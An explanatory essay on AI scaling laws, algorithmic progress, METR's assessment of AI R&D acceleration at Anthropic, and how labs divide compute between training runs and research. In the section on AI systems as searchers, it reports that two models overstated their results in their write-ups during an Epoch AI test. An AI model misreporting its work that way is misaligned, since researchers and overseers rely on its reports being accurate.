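Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly partly because of how researchers score the test. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. With 80% accuracy on each digit, it gets the full answer right about 11% of the time. At 90% it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. If researchers score only full answers, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy on each digit improved steadily. Finer scoring can make such changes easier to forecast, but it doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test.

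Forecasters have made more exact predictions since the philosophers wrote. METR's trend in task length, for example, implies that models will complete tasks of a given length by a given date, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. But the trend, like the rest of the capability record, reflects more than compute, so checking the prediction tests a forecast about the industry rather than the scaling hypothesis. The trend also predicts only how long the tasks will be, not which kinds of work models will learn to do.

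Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions before an experiment. A lab could do this with very little effort by recording which tasks it expects a model to pass before each large run. After several runs, its executives would know how much to trust the next set of predictions.

### Are the returns too small?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote the Forethought essay that described scaling as "poor but predictable". He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under the 2020 scaling law, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so a 10% improvement in accuracy takes 6.7 times as much compute. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the compute it requires grows that steeply.

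Ord argues that better methods haven't changed this pattern. If they cut the compute needed for any given result by two thirds each year, a developer can get more improvement from the same compute, but each further 10% improvement still takes 6.7 times as much compute as the last.

He argues that impressive progress over time has come from rapidly growing spending, but he doesn't conclude that companies should stop. In 2020, they could afford to spend thousands of times more than the largest experiments had cost, and a system able to do much of the work humans do would be worth far more than that. Profits might also grow faster than accuracy.

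The best reply is that small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability. Between GPT-3.5 and the first OpenAI models to solve open mathematical problems, the loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.76, so accuracy by Ord's definition rose by only 30%. If the 20th-power rule applied, this gain would take about 200 times the effective compute. This is only a rough guide, because the rule comes from older models and different text. At the twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute that Ord cites, a 200-fold increase would take a little over two years.

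A small exponent in a scaling trend can't show whether scaling is a good or bad investment. That depends on what the new abilities are worth, which loss doesn't measure.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1. On a mathematics test, using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL trend was half as steep on these charts, so matching the larger gain would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

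Early increases in RL nevertheless improved models for little extra compute, because RL started as a tiny part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. If the two use equal compute, as an xAI chart suggested in July 2025 for Grok 4, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before scaling RL further became expensive. Developers would then depend mainly on having models reason for longer, which costs money each time someone uses the model.

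Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the size of the burden and how long it will last. The o1 charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and at smaller scales one RL method has shown more than twice the slope of another. Costs also fall quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, one model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. The newer model's price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, although benchmarks may overstate what cheap models can do.

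Ord's arithmetic about the shares of compute is sound even if the slope is wrong, because once RL makes up half of training compute, scaling it further adds substantially to the total. But OpenAI's pre-training loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, after Ord had written that pre-training had stalled. So even if scaling RL now takes much more compute, labs can still improve their models through pre-training.

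### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that size is a poor guide to performance. She made the same argument in an earlier essay on government rules that use compute to identify risky models, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). There she points out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM with less than a twentieth of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best average score for models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

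She also suggests that companies still choose larger models partly because the work fits easily into quarterly planning, as well as being less risky. If so, a company's schedule may lead it to choose scaling even when another project has a higher expected return.

But the number of parameters is not the same as compute. Meta trained its small Llama 3 model on an enormous amount of text, which changes the comparison considerably:

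| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Loss by the 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.99 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.95 |

Llama 3 8B took more compute to train than BLOOM, and the formula correctly predicts that it would be the better model. But the formula wrongly predicts that Falcon would beat Llama 3 8B. Longer training can't explain why Llama 3 8B did better than Falcon, so this result supports Hooker. The formula assumes that every model was trained with the same data and methods, and Meta's were evidently better.

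Clear scaling laws don't cover the effect of changing a model's training data. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay presented as practical experience rather than settled science, notes that such laws exist only for loss on a fixed kind of data. The effect of better data can be large because ordinary internet text contains so little of what users want. The essay argues that a model learns gossip and forum styles from such text long before it learns advanced mathematics. If developers choose text with more mathematics and code, a much smaller model can learn those skills.

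Small models often benefit from large ones. Hooker lists distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, among the reasons small models have improved. Epoch AI describes the same process for reasoning models and adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle. A company that wants a cheap model can therefore rely on someone else to build a large one first, but a company at the frontier usually has to build its own.

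### Text, electricity and money

A scaling law can still hold when developers no longer have the means to keep scaling. Ord made this distinction in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), after reports that labs' gains from larger pre-training runs were too small to justify the cost.

Text is scarce partly because of the 2022 correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens. (Llama 3's dataset was larger, so the estimate must be rough or use a strict standard of quality.) In Chinchilla's proportions, 10 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, only slightly more than GPT-4's. If training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, the largest runs in 2030 will use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. In the same proportions, a run that size would need roughly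 800 trillion tokens, or 80 times the stock. Under the 2020 advice, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would require only 12 times as much text.

Developers can add images, video and synthetic data to their training text. Video alone could supply at least 100 times as many tokens as high-quality text, but a video frame usually contains less useful information than a paragraph. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere, errors can accumulate as models train on other models' output. A shortage of text may therefore slow progress in some subjects long before it does in others.

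Electricity and chips look less likely to stop growth before 2030. The report, published in February 2026, projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. It estimates that new power supplies and links between data centres in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, which covers much of that range but not the top. Chip production could allow training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, ten times what the current trend requires.

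The report's conclusions about money are less certain, because nobody knows whether companies and investors will keep spending at this rate. The trend depends partly on people's belief in it. Lenders finance data centres because they expect better models. If they stopped expecting them, growth in compute would slow even if the scaling laws still held.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists three ways scaling could reach a limit. It could become too expensive or outrun the supply of materials and equipment, developers could run short of suitable data, or the current approach could stop producing much improvement. The loss curve would give a planner direct warning only of declining returns. A company that ran out of money would stop adding points to the curve, even if returns had not declined.

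### A 2024 forecast that scaling would stall

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued that trends in technology often end without warning. Airliners got faster for decades and then stopped, largely because airlines cared more about saving fuel than about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might have a couple of tenfold increases in scale left, or might already have reached the limit.

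Progress has not stalled since the essay appeared. Epoch AI's capability index had begun rising faster shortly before then, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that capability was no longer the main barrier to adoption, and that building bigger models therefore made little business sense. Companies have since earned far more from more capable models, although lower prices also helped.

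Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast have been more accurate. They expected developers to train smaller models for longer, which fits what is known of models such as Llama 3. They doubted that synthetic data could replace human text in general, but allowed that models might learn from their own output in fields such as programming. Labs have since trained reasoning models on millions of solutions that the models wrote themselves and a computer could check. Narayanan and Kapoor were right about this exception but seem to have underestimated its value.

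Their most confident claim was that there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence. The claim remains untested because no leading lab has relied on scaling alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it.

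Narayanan and Kapoor soon became more cautious about predicting a stall. In a follow-up essay, *Is AI progress slowing down?*, they said it was premature to declare model scaling dead, as many people in the industry were doing. A lab that had stopped improving its pre-training because of those declarations would have been at a disadvantage when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026.

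## How should compute be split between larger runs and the search for new methods?

If much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently, a research director has a reason to move chips from large training runs to the search for better methods. How many to move depends on how much changing the training procedure would improve results. A scaling study can't measure this because, as Emadi points out, it holds the procedure fixed. Researchers have tried to estimate it from the history of the field and, more recently, from one company's internal data.

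### Dividing progress between compute and methods

To compare better methods with more compute, researchers express a method's improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. A method has a compute multiplier of 3 if it gets the same result with a third of the compute. Effective compute is training compute times this multiplier, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

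Gains from compute and methods multiply, so analysts use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total growth. Forethought cites yearly growth of fourfold for compute and threefold for methods, which puts the share due to methods at ln(3)/ln(12), or about 44%.

This division doesn't show what would have happened with less compute. If labs needed large experiments to find the better methods, part of that 44% also depended on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the extreme case, in which all progress in methods depends on compute. If compute for training and experiments grew half as fast, the length of task that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are disputable, partly because they rule out AI systems speeding up their own development through software alone.

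The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They concluded that better methods made pre-training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in training runs grew about ten-million-fold, so methods account for 38% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

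An estimate of this kind has to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, and newer models usually had both. According to one later critique, correcting for this could reduce the 22,000 figure by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older methods one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

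The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains, including the one from replacing an older design called the LSTM with the transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the team measured only a 7.9-fold gain when it tested them all together. Including published estimates for changes the team hadn't tested, such as better data, still left the total below 100-fold.

Most of the missing progress seems to come from gains that grow with scale. When the team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target loss and 1/29 to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to a typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage in compute. At that scale, the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes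 together contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller scales. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published advice on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The two changes still accounted for most of the progress when the team raised or lowered the difference between the curves' exponents by 25%. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size in 2023.

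Scale-dependent gains also make it hard to define a rate of progress. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network runs for each token, which roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given loss. Suppose a lab trains a larger model of this type every year and discovers nothing new. Its methods appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the designs widens as compute grows, but they remain about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. If much of the historical rate of progress came from running old discoveries at a larger scale, that rate overstates how much a search for new methods would improve on a lab's current ones.

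### Training efficiency and the price of a score

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a much faster rate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, with the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falling about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

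That figure measures the cost of running a model, while Ho's and Gundlach's figures measure the compute used to train one. Cheaper chips, smaller models and lower profit margins can all reduce the cost of reaching a given score without making training more efficient. For example, a company that switched from the larger to the smaller of the two models compared in the first section would cut its customers' costs sevenfold without any improvement in training.

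Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of the training estimates, which also disagree:

| Source of the estimate | What became more efficient | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to the scale of the largest runs | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | About 3-fold |
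| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | The whole training process | 3.5-fold |
| Ho, 2026 | The whole training process | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | The cost of running a model that reaches a given score | 13-fold |

The rates for the whole training process include RL and other post-training, so they should be higher than the rates for pre-training. The gap between 3.5 and 10 is harder to explain. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, and any error in those estimates directly affects the estimate of efficiency. A planner should use one of the training rates, but even those measure a whole field's progress over a year, not what one lab would gain by adding chips to its search for new methods.

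### Can researchers replace compute?

A lab can search harder by hiring researchers or by giving its present researchers more compute. Economists describe the combined effect with a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A simple one for AI research is

progress = (½ × L^r + ½ × E^r)^(1/r)

where L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, both relative to today's level. The number r depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is σ, then r = 1 − 1/σ. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E.

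The elasticity matters a great deal if a lab increases only one input. With compute fixed, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.3 times as fast | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | No limit |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

If labour and compute are complements, a lab soon has more ideas than it has the compute to test, and even an infinite supply of researchers would only double the speed of research.

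Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how leading labs changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. They found that compute and researchers were substitutes in one version of their model but complements in another, which accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models.

The two versions differ on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If tests on small models are enough, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of tests each year even as final runs grow. If a test has to be a certain fraction of the size of the final run, the same chips allow fewer tests each year. Scaling ladders work well for some choices and badly for others, so which version is right probably depends on the kind of research. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

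One proposal is that labs could measure how labour and compute affect research progress by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Company budgets also give some evidence of how much compute contributes to progress relative to staff. If a lab spends efficiently and the elasticity is about 1, each input's share of spending equals its exponent in the production function, the percentage by which progress rises when that input grows by 1%. Compute takes about 70% of what Z.ai spends on R&D compute and staff, which suggests that a given percentage increase in compute would speed up its research more than the same increase in staff. But this assumes that Z.ai's managers already know the right split, which is what an outsider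 would be trying to learn.

### What sped up at Anthropic

In 2026, outsiders had an unusual chance to study these inputs at a frontier lab. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

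METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

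Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

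Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% depends more than the doubling on evidence that METR saw but cannot publish, so it is less well supported.

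In a reply, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives too little credit to compute for experiments. He uses a production function from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute. Progress then becomes K times as fast, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute.

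The split is sensitive to the exponents. If the exponent for compute were 0.7, as Z.ai's budget suggests, AI's share would be only 24%. It would be larger if Anthropic couldn't get the extra chips quickly or cheaply.

Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the public accounts only partly support him. An input can explain an acceleration only if its own growth sped up. Anthropic's total spending on compute in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier, close to its usual fourfold growth. However, the share going to R&D seems to have risen from roughly 60% in 2025 to perhaps 70%, so R&D compute may have grown somewhat faster than the total. The large jump in total spending came in the third quarter, long after the acceleration began. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute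 allocation among three measurements the company has begun to share, and a long enough series could show whether growth in R&D compute sped up.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as causing an acceleration. Suppose Anthropic bought extra chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers so productive. Without AI, Anthropic would have had neither the added productivity nor the reason to buy the chips, so METR could fairly credit AI with the full 80%. But if a government had capped R&D compute, the part of the acceleration that needed the extra chips would not have happened, even with the same AI. Tadepalli has this second case in mind, since he thinks his result favours regulating R&D compute.

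The role of compute also affects how much help each researcher must be getting. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence, reasons backwards from the doubling of overall progress. If training compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to produce that doubling. Forethought's growth rates imply about 3.3 times as fast, while Cotra's own range is 2 to 3. She gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so if compute grows only at its old rate, labour must rise by the square of her range, or 4 to 9 times. Her rough estimate is 10 times, because later discoveries are harder to make.

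If experiment compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli suggests, no squaring would be needed, and a two- to threefold increase in labour would have been enough at the start. Anthropic staff informally report a 12-fold gain, which fits Cotra's version better. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and typical answers in a METR survey of technical workers ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

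### AI systems as searchers

Labs now also use compute to run AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab can therefore use compute to add research labour without hiring anyone.

These systems are much better at some parts of research than others. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

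The test covered one method, so it can't show how often AI systems would succeed across a whole research programme. It is also consistent with METR's findings, because an assistant that writes and runs experiments ten times as fast can greatly speed up a researcher who knows which experiments to try, even if the assistant rarely produces good ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures. That would limit the overall gain in efficiency. Suppose two necessary parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient would reduce total compute to 55% of the original, and even if that part needed no compute at all, the total would only fall to 50%. Progress would be fast at first and slow down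 once the other part used most of the compute.

They also estimate whether AI-assisted research could keep accelerating without more people or chips. Over the period they study, research effort and the efficiency of methods both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort eventually doubles the efficiency. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to Epoch AI's capability index. For research to keep accelerating, each extra point must therefore make it at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

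The team's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. At that level, a 1% gain in efficiency produces better AI researchers, who add a further gain of about 0.6%, so each round of gains is smaller than the last. The inputs to this estimate are very uncertain, and the team expects the figure to rise. Even below the threshold, a larger training run also produces a model that can help with the next search for new methods.

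### A break-even calculation

Suppose a lab spends a fraction f of its compute on a search before a single training run. With probability p, the search finds a method with compute multiplier m, and otherwise it finds nothing. The run gets the remaining 1 − f of the budget. On average, the search changes the logarithm of the run's effective compute by ln(1 − f) + p × ln(m), so it pays for itself if

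p > −ln(1 − f) / ln(m)

Using the logarithm makes sense if each doubling of effective compute is worth about the same amount. This is roughly true of the capability index, which rises about 4.5 points per doubling. Cutting a run to a tenth of its size lowers the score by about 15 points, a little more than the best models gained in a typical recent year. A threefold improvement in method raises it by about 7.

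The table shows the lowest probability at which the search breaks even:

| Share of budget spent on search | Method worth 3× | Method worth 10× | Method worth 50× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 90% | Impossible | 1.00 | 0.59 |

A small search is easy to justify, since a one-in-ten chance of a threefold gain is enough to justify using a tenth of the budget. If the search takes 90% of the budget, the break-even probability for a threefold gain is 2.1, which is impossible. Even a guaranteed threefold gain would leave the lab with less than a third of the effective compute it would have had by using the whole budget for the larger run.

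The last column applies to the earlier choice between a tenfold larger run and 20 exploratory projects, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one project succeeds is 64%, slightly above the 59% threshold, so the projects are the better choice. If each project's chance were below about 4.3%, the larger run would be better.

A lab can use a good method more than once. Suppose it has the same compute budget in three successive years, uses 90% of the first year's budget on a search, and applies whatever it finds to all three runs. The search is worthwhile if ln(1 − f) + 3p × ln(m) is above zero, where f is the share of the first year's budget used on the search, p is the probability that it succeeds, and m is the gain from the new method. For a threefold gain, the required probability falls from 2.1 with one run, which is impossible, to about 0.70 with three, which a confident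 research director might accept.

### What the 90% can mean

In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to work other than the final training runs of released models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar estimate for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, so the pattern isn't limited to companies that sell chatbots. Companies search for better methods every year and keep the ones they find, which can justify such a split even though a single search for a threefold gain could not.

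Suppose a lab always spends 90% of its compute on search and makes its methods three times as efficient each year. Compared with a lab that does no research and puts all its compute into training, it has 0.3 times the effective compute in the first year, 0.9 times in the second, and 2.7 times in the third. After that it pulls further ahead every year.

That shows only that 90% can be better than nothing. Cutting the search from 90% of the budget to 80% would double the final run, so the last ninth of the search has to be worth a doubling of effective compute. If efficiency eventually grows as search compute to the power s, the split that gives the most effective compute is

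f = s / (1 + s)

If compute is the only research input, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that s = 1, which makes the best share of compute for search 50%. The fastest estimate of progress, tenfold a year, gives an s of about 2.1 and a share of 68%. Research also needs people, which makes s smaller. A 90% share would be best only if s were 9, meaning that doubling the search compute eventually made training 512 times as efficient.

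It is more likely that most of the 90%, including trial runs and synthetic data, isn't a search for compute multipliers than that companies are searching far too much. If half of the 90% goes toward making the next model, the search takes 45% of the budget, which is within the range the formula supports. A company may also keep its final run small for reasons unrelated to research, such as the cost of running a larger model for customers. The 90% therefore isn't good evidence that a lab values new methods nine times as much as scale.

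### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats a method's multiplier as the same at every size, but the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Suppose a method is worth 3× in a full-size run, and its multiplier rises by 60% with each tenfold increase in compute. A lab that spent 90% of its budget finding the method would have a tenth left for the run, where the method would be worth about 1.9×. The effect reverses if the lab expects much more compute later, because the same discovery will be worth more in each new run.

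Rivals can also copy what a lab discovers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. In the three-year example, if competitors learn the method after one year, the lab still has better models in all three years but leads in only one. A lab that cares mostly about its lead would then face the original threshold of 2.1 and shouldn't search. If every lab reasoned that way, none would search for new methods.

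Copying another lab's methods is slow and incomplete. Epoch AI points out that a lab that understood a rival's method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

Some research needs a large model, so a larger run can be part of the search for new methods. For example, a lab that made its final runs a tenth of the size to free compute for more experiments might have missed chain-of-thought prompting. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse but large ones better.

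Many useful findings aren't compute multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the changes they tested barely reduced the compute needed but made training much less likely to fail. FlashAttention, a method for running one part of the transformer, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, doesn't make pre-training more efficient. It would have been worth nothing by the break-even formula, even though it helped turn text predictors into assistants that people pay to use.

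## Does scaling crowd out other research, and how do those with little computing power choose?

Some critics think the whole field neglects ideas whose value is hard to predict, because a reliable scaling trend makes larger training runs easy to justify.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever is the most prominent critic to argue that scaling has crowded out other research. He worked on both AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and GPT-3, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had been in an age of research from 2012 to 2020, when people tried different ideas and followed up whatever looked interesting, and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said scaling laws and GPT-3 had given everyone a recipe for improving models, which companies loved because it was a much safer investment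 than paying researchers to "come up with something".

Sutskever said that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started doing the same thing and the industry ended up with more companies than ideas. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and he expected a return to the age of research, "just with big computers".

Many people took this to mean that scaling was finished. Three days later, Sutskever clarified that current methods would keep improving but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). His prediction of continued improvement has held up well, since OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than before. His claim that something would still be missing is much harder to check because he didn't say what it would let a model do.

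He cites past breakthroughs that needed surprisingly little compute. AlexNet was trained on two GPUs, the graphics chips that AI developers use. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 GPUs, which he thinks is equivalent to about two of today's. The paper estimates that training its largest model took 2.3 × 10^19 operations. One H800 chip at 25% utilisation could do that in about 26 hours, for roughly $50.

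Patel objected that the transformer didn't become famous immediately and that researchers adopted it as results with more and more compute showed its value. Sutskever agreed. GPT-3, which convinced much of the field, took about 14,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the 2017 paper. Sutskever also recalled that in the 1990s people had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. His examples show that a small group can invent an important method but may need someone else's chips to prove its value.

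SSI has the same problem. Patel asked how SSI, which had raised $3 billion in total, would pick the next transformer out of 50 ideas when OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever replied that other companies need much of their compute for customers and divide the rest among many products and types of data.

A rough calculation supports him. If SSI spent half its money on renting chips at $2 an hour, it would get 750 million chip-hours. At 15% utilisation, chips like the H100 would perform about 4 × 10^26 operations in that time. Divided equally among 50 ideas, that is 8 × 10^24 each, or 40% of GPT-4's training compute. SSI could therefore test every idea seriously once, but couldn't retry those that failed because of poor tuning. It could use small tests to remove the weakest ideas first, but these would carry all the risks that scaling ladders carry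 for unfamiliar methods.

### How chips help decide which ideas win

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers may therefore all work on the same things for reasons other than a lack of imagination.

Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had invented most of its ingredients by the end of the 1980s, but the field took decades to accept it as promising. Ordinary processors spent much of their time waiting for data from memory, which made them very slow at the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. Engineers had designed GPUs for video games, but they happened to suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could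 recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems built from logical rules. Anyone who preferred neural networks had to write most of the code in lower-level languages.

Chip designers now know about neural networks, but the hardware lottery continues in a changed form. When Hooker wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so designers concentrated on methods that customers already used. She gives the example of capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images. Two Google researchers found that these ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, which are optimised for matrix multiplication.

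A scaling comparison can hide this problem or exaggerate it, depending on the unit of compute. Suppose a new method needs half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same loss, but uses only 5% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 35% for the transformer. The new method is twice as efficient in FLOP but takes 3.5 times as many chip-hours. If engineers raised its utilisation to 17.5%, the two would take the same number of chip-hours, but few companies will pay for that work until there is good evidence that the method works.

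Something similar happens with tuning. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a method that becomes popular attracts follow-up research, and researchers then find better settings for it, which improves its results and makes it more popular still. (The bias can also go the other way, as in the optimizer studies that compared new methods with a poorly tuned AdamW.)

A trend can therefore be partly self-fulfilling. When transformers get good results, companies build chips and software for them, which makes later transformers cheaper to train and improves their results. Researchers who then measure the trend correctly will find that transformers give the best return on money, even if another design would have done better with the same investment. Hooker admits it is very hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her argument is a reason to doubt that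 the winning method is the best possible one, but it can't be used to identify a better one.

### Has AI research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) picked out the AI papers from the 1.84 million papers that researchers had posted on a large public server by August 2020. They used software to group the words in the abstracts into topics, then measured the diversity of those topics in three ways to see whether the field had narrowed.

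The simplest measure is balance. A field in which ten topics each have a tenth of the papers is more balanced than one in which a single topic has 91% and nine others have 1% each. Another measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores their size, so a field can score well if a few people still work on very unusual subjects. A third measure combines balance and difference. On the two measures that include balance, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. Several checks with other methods gave similar results, and some showed signs of a decline.

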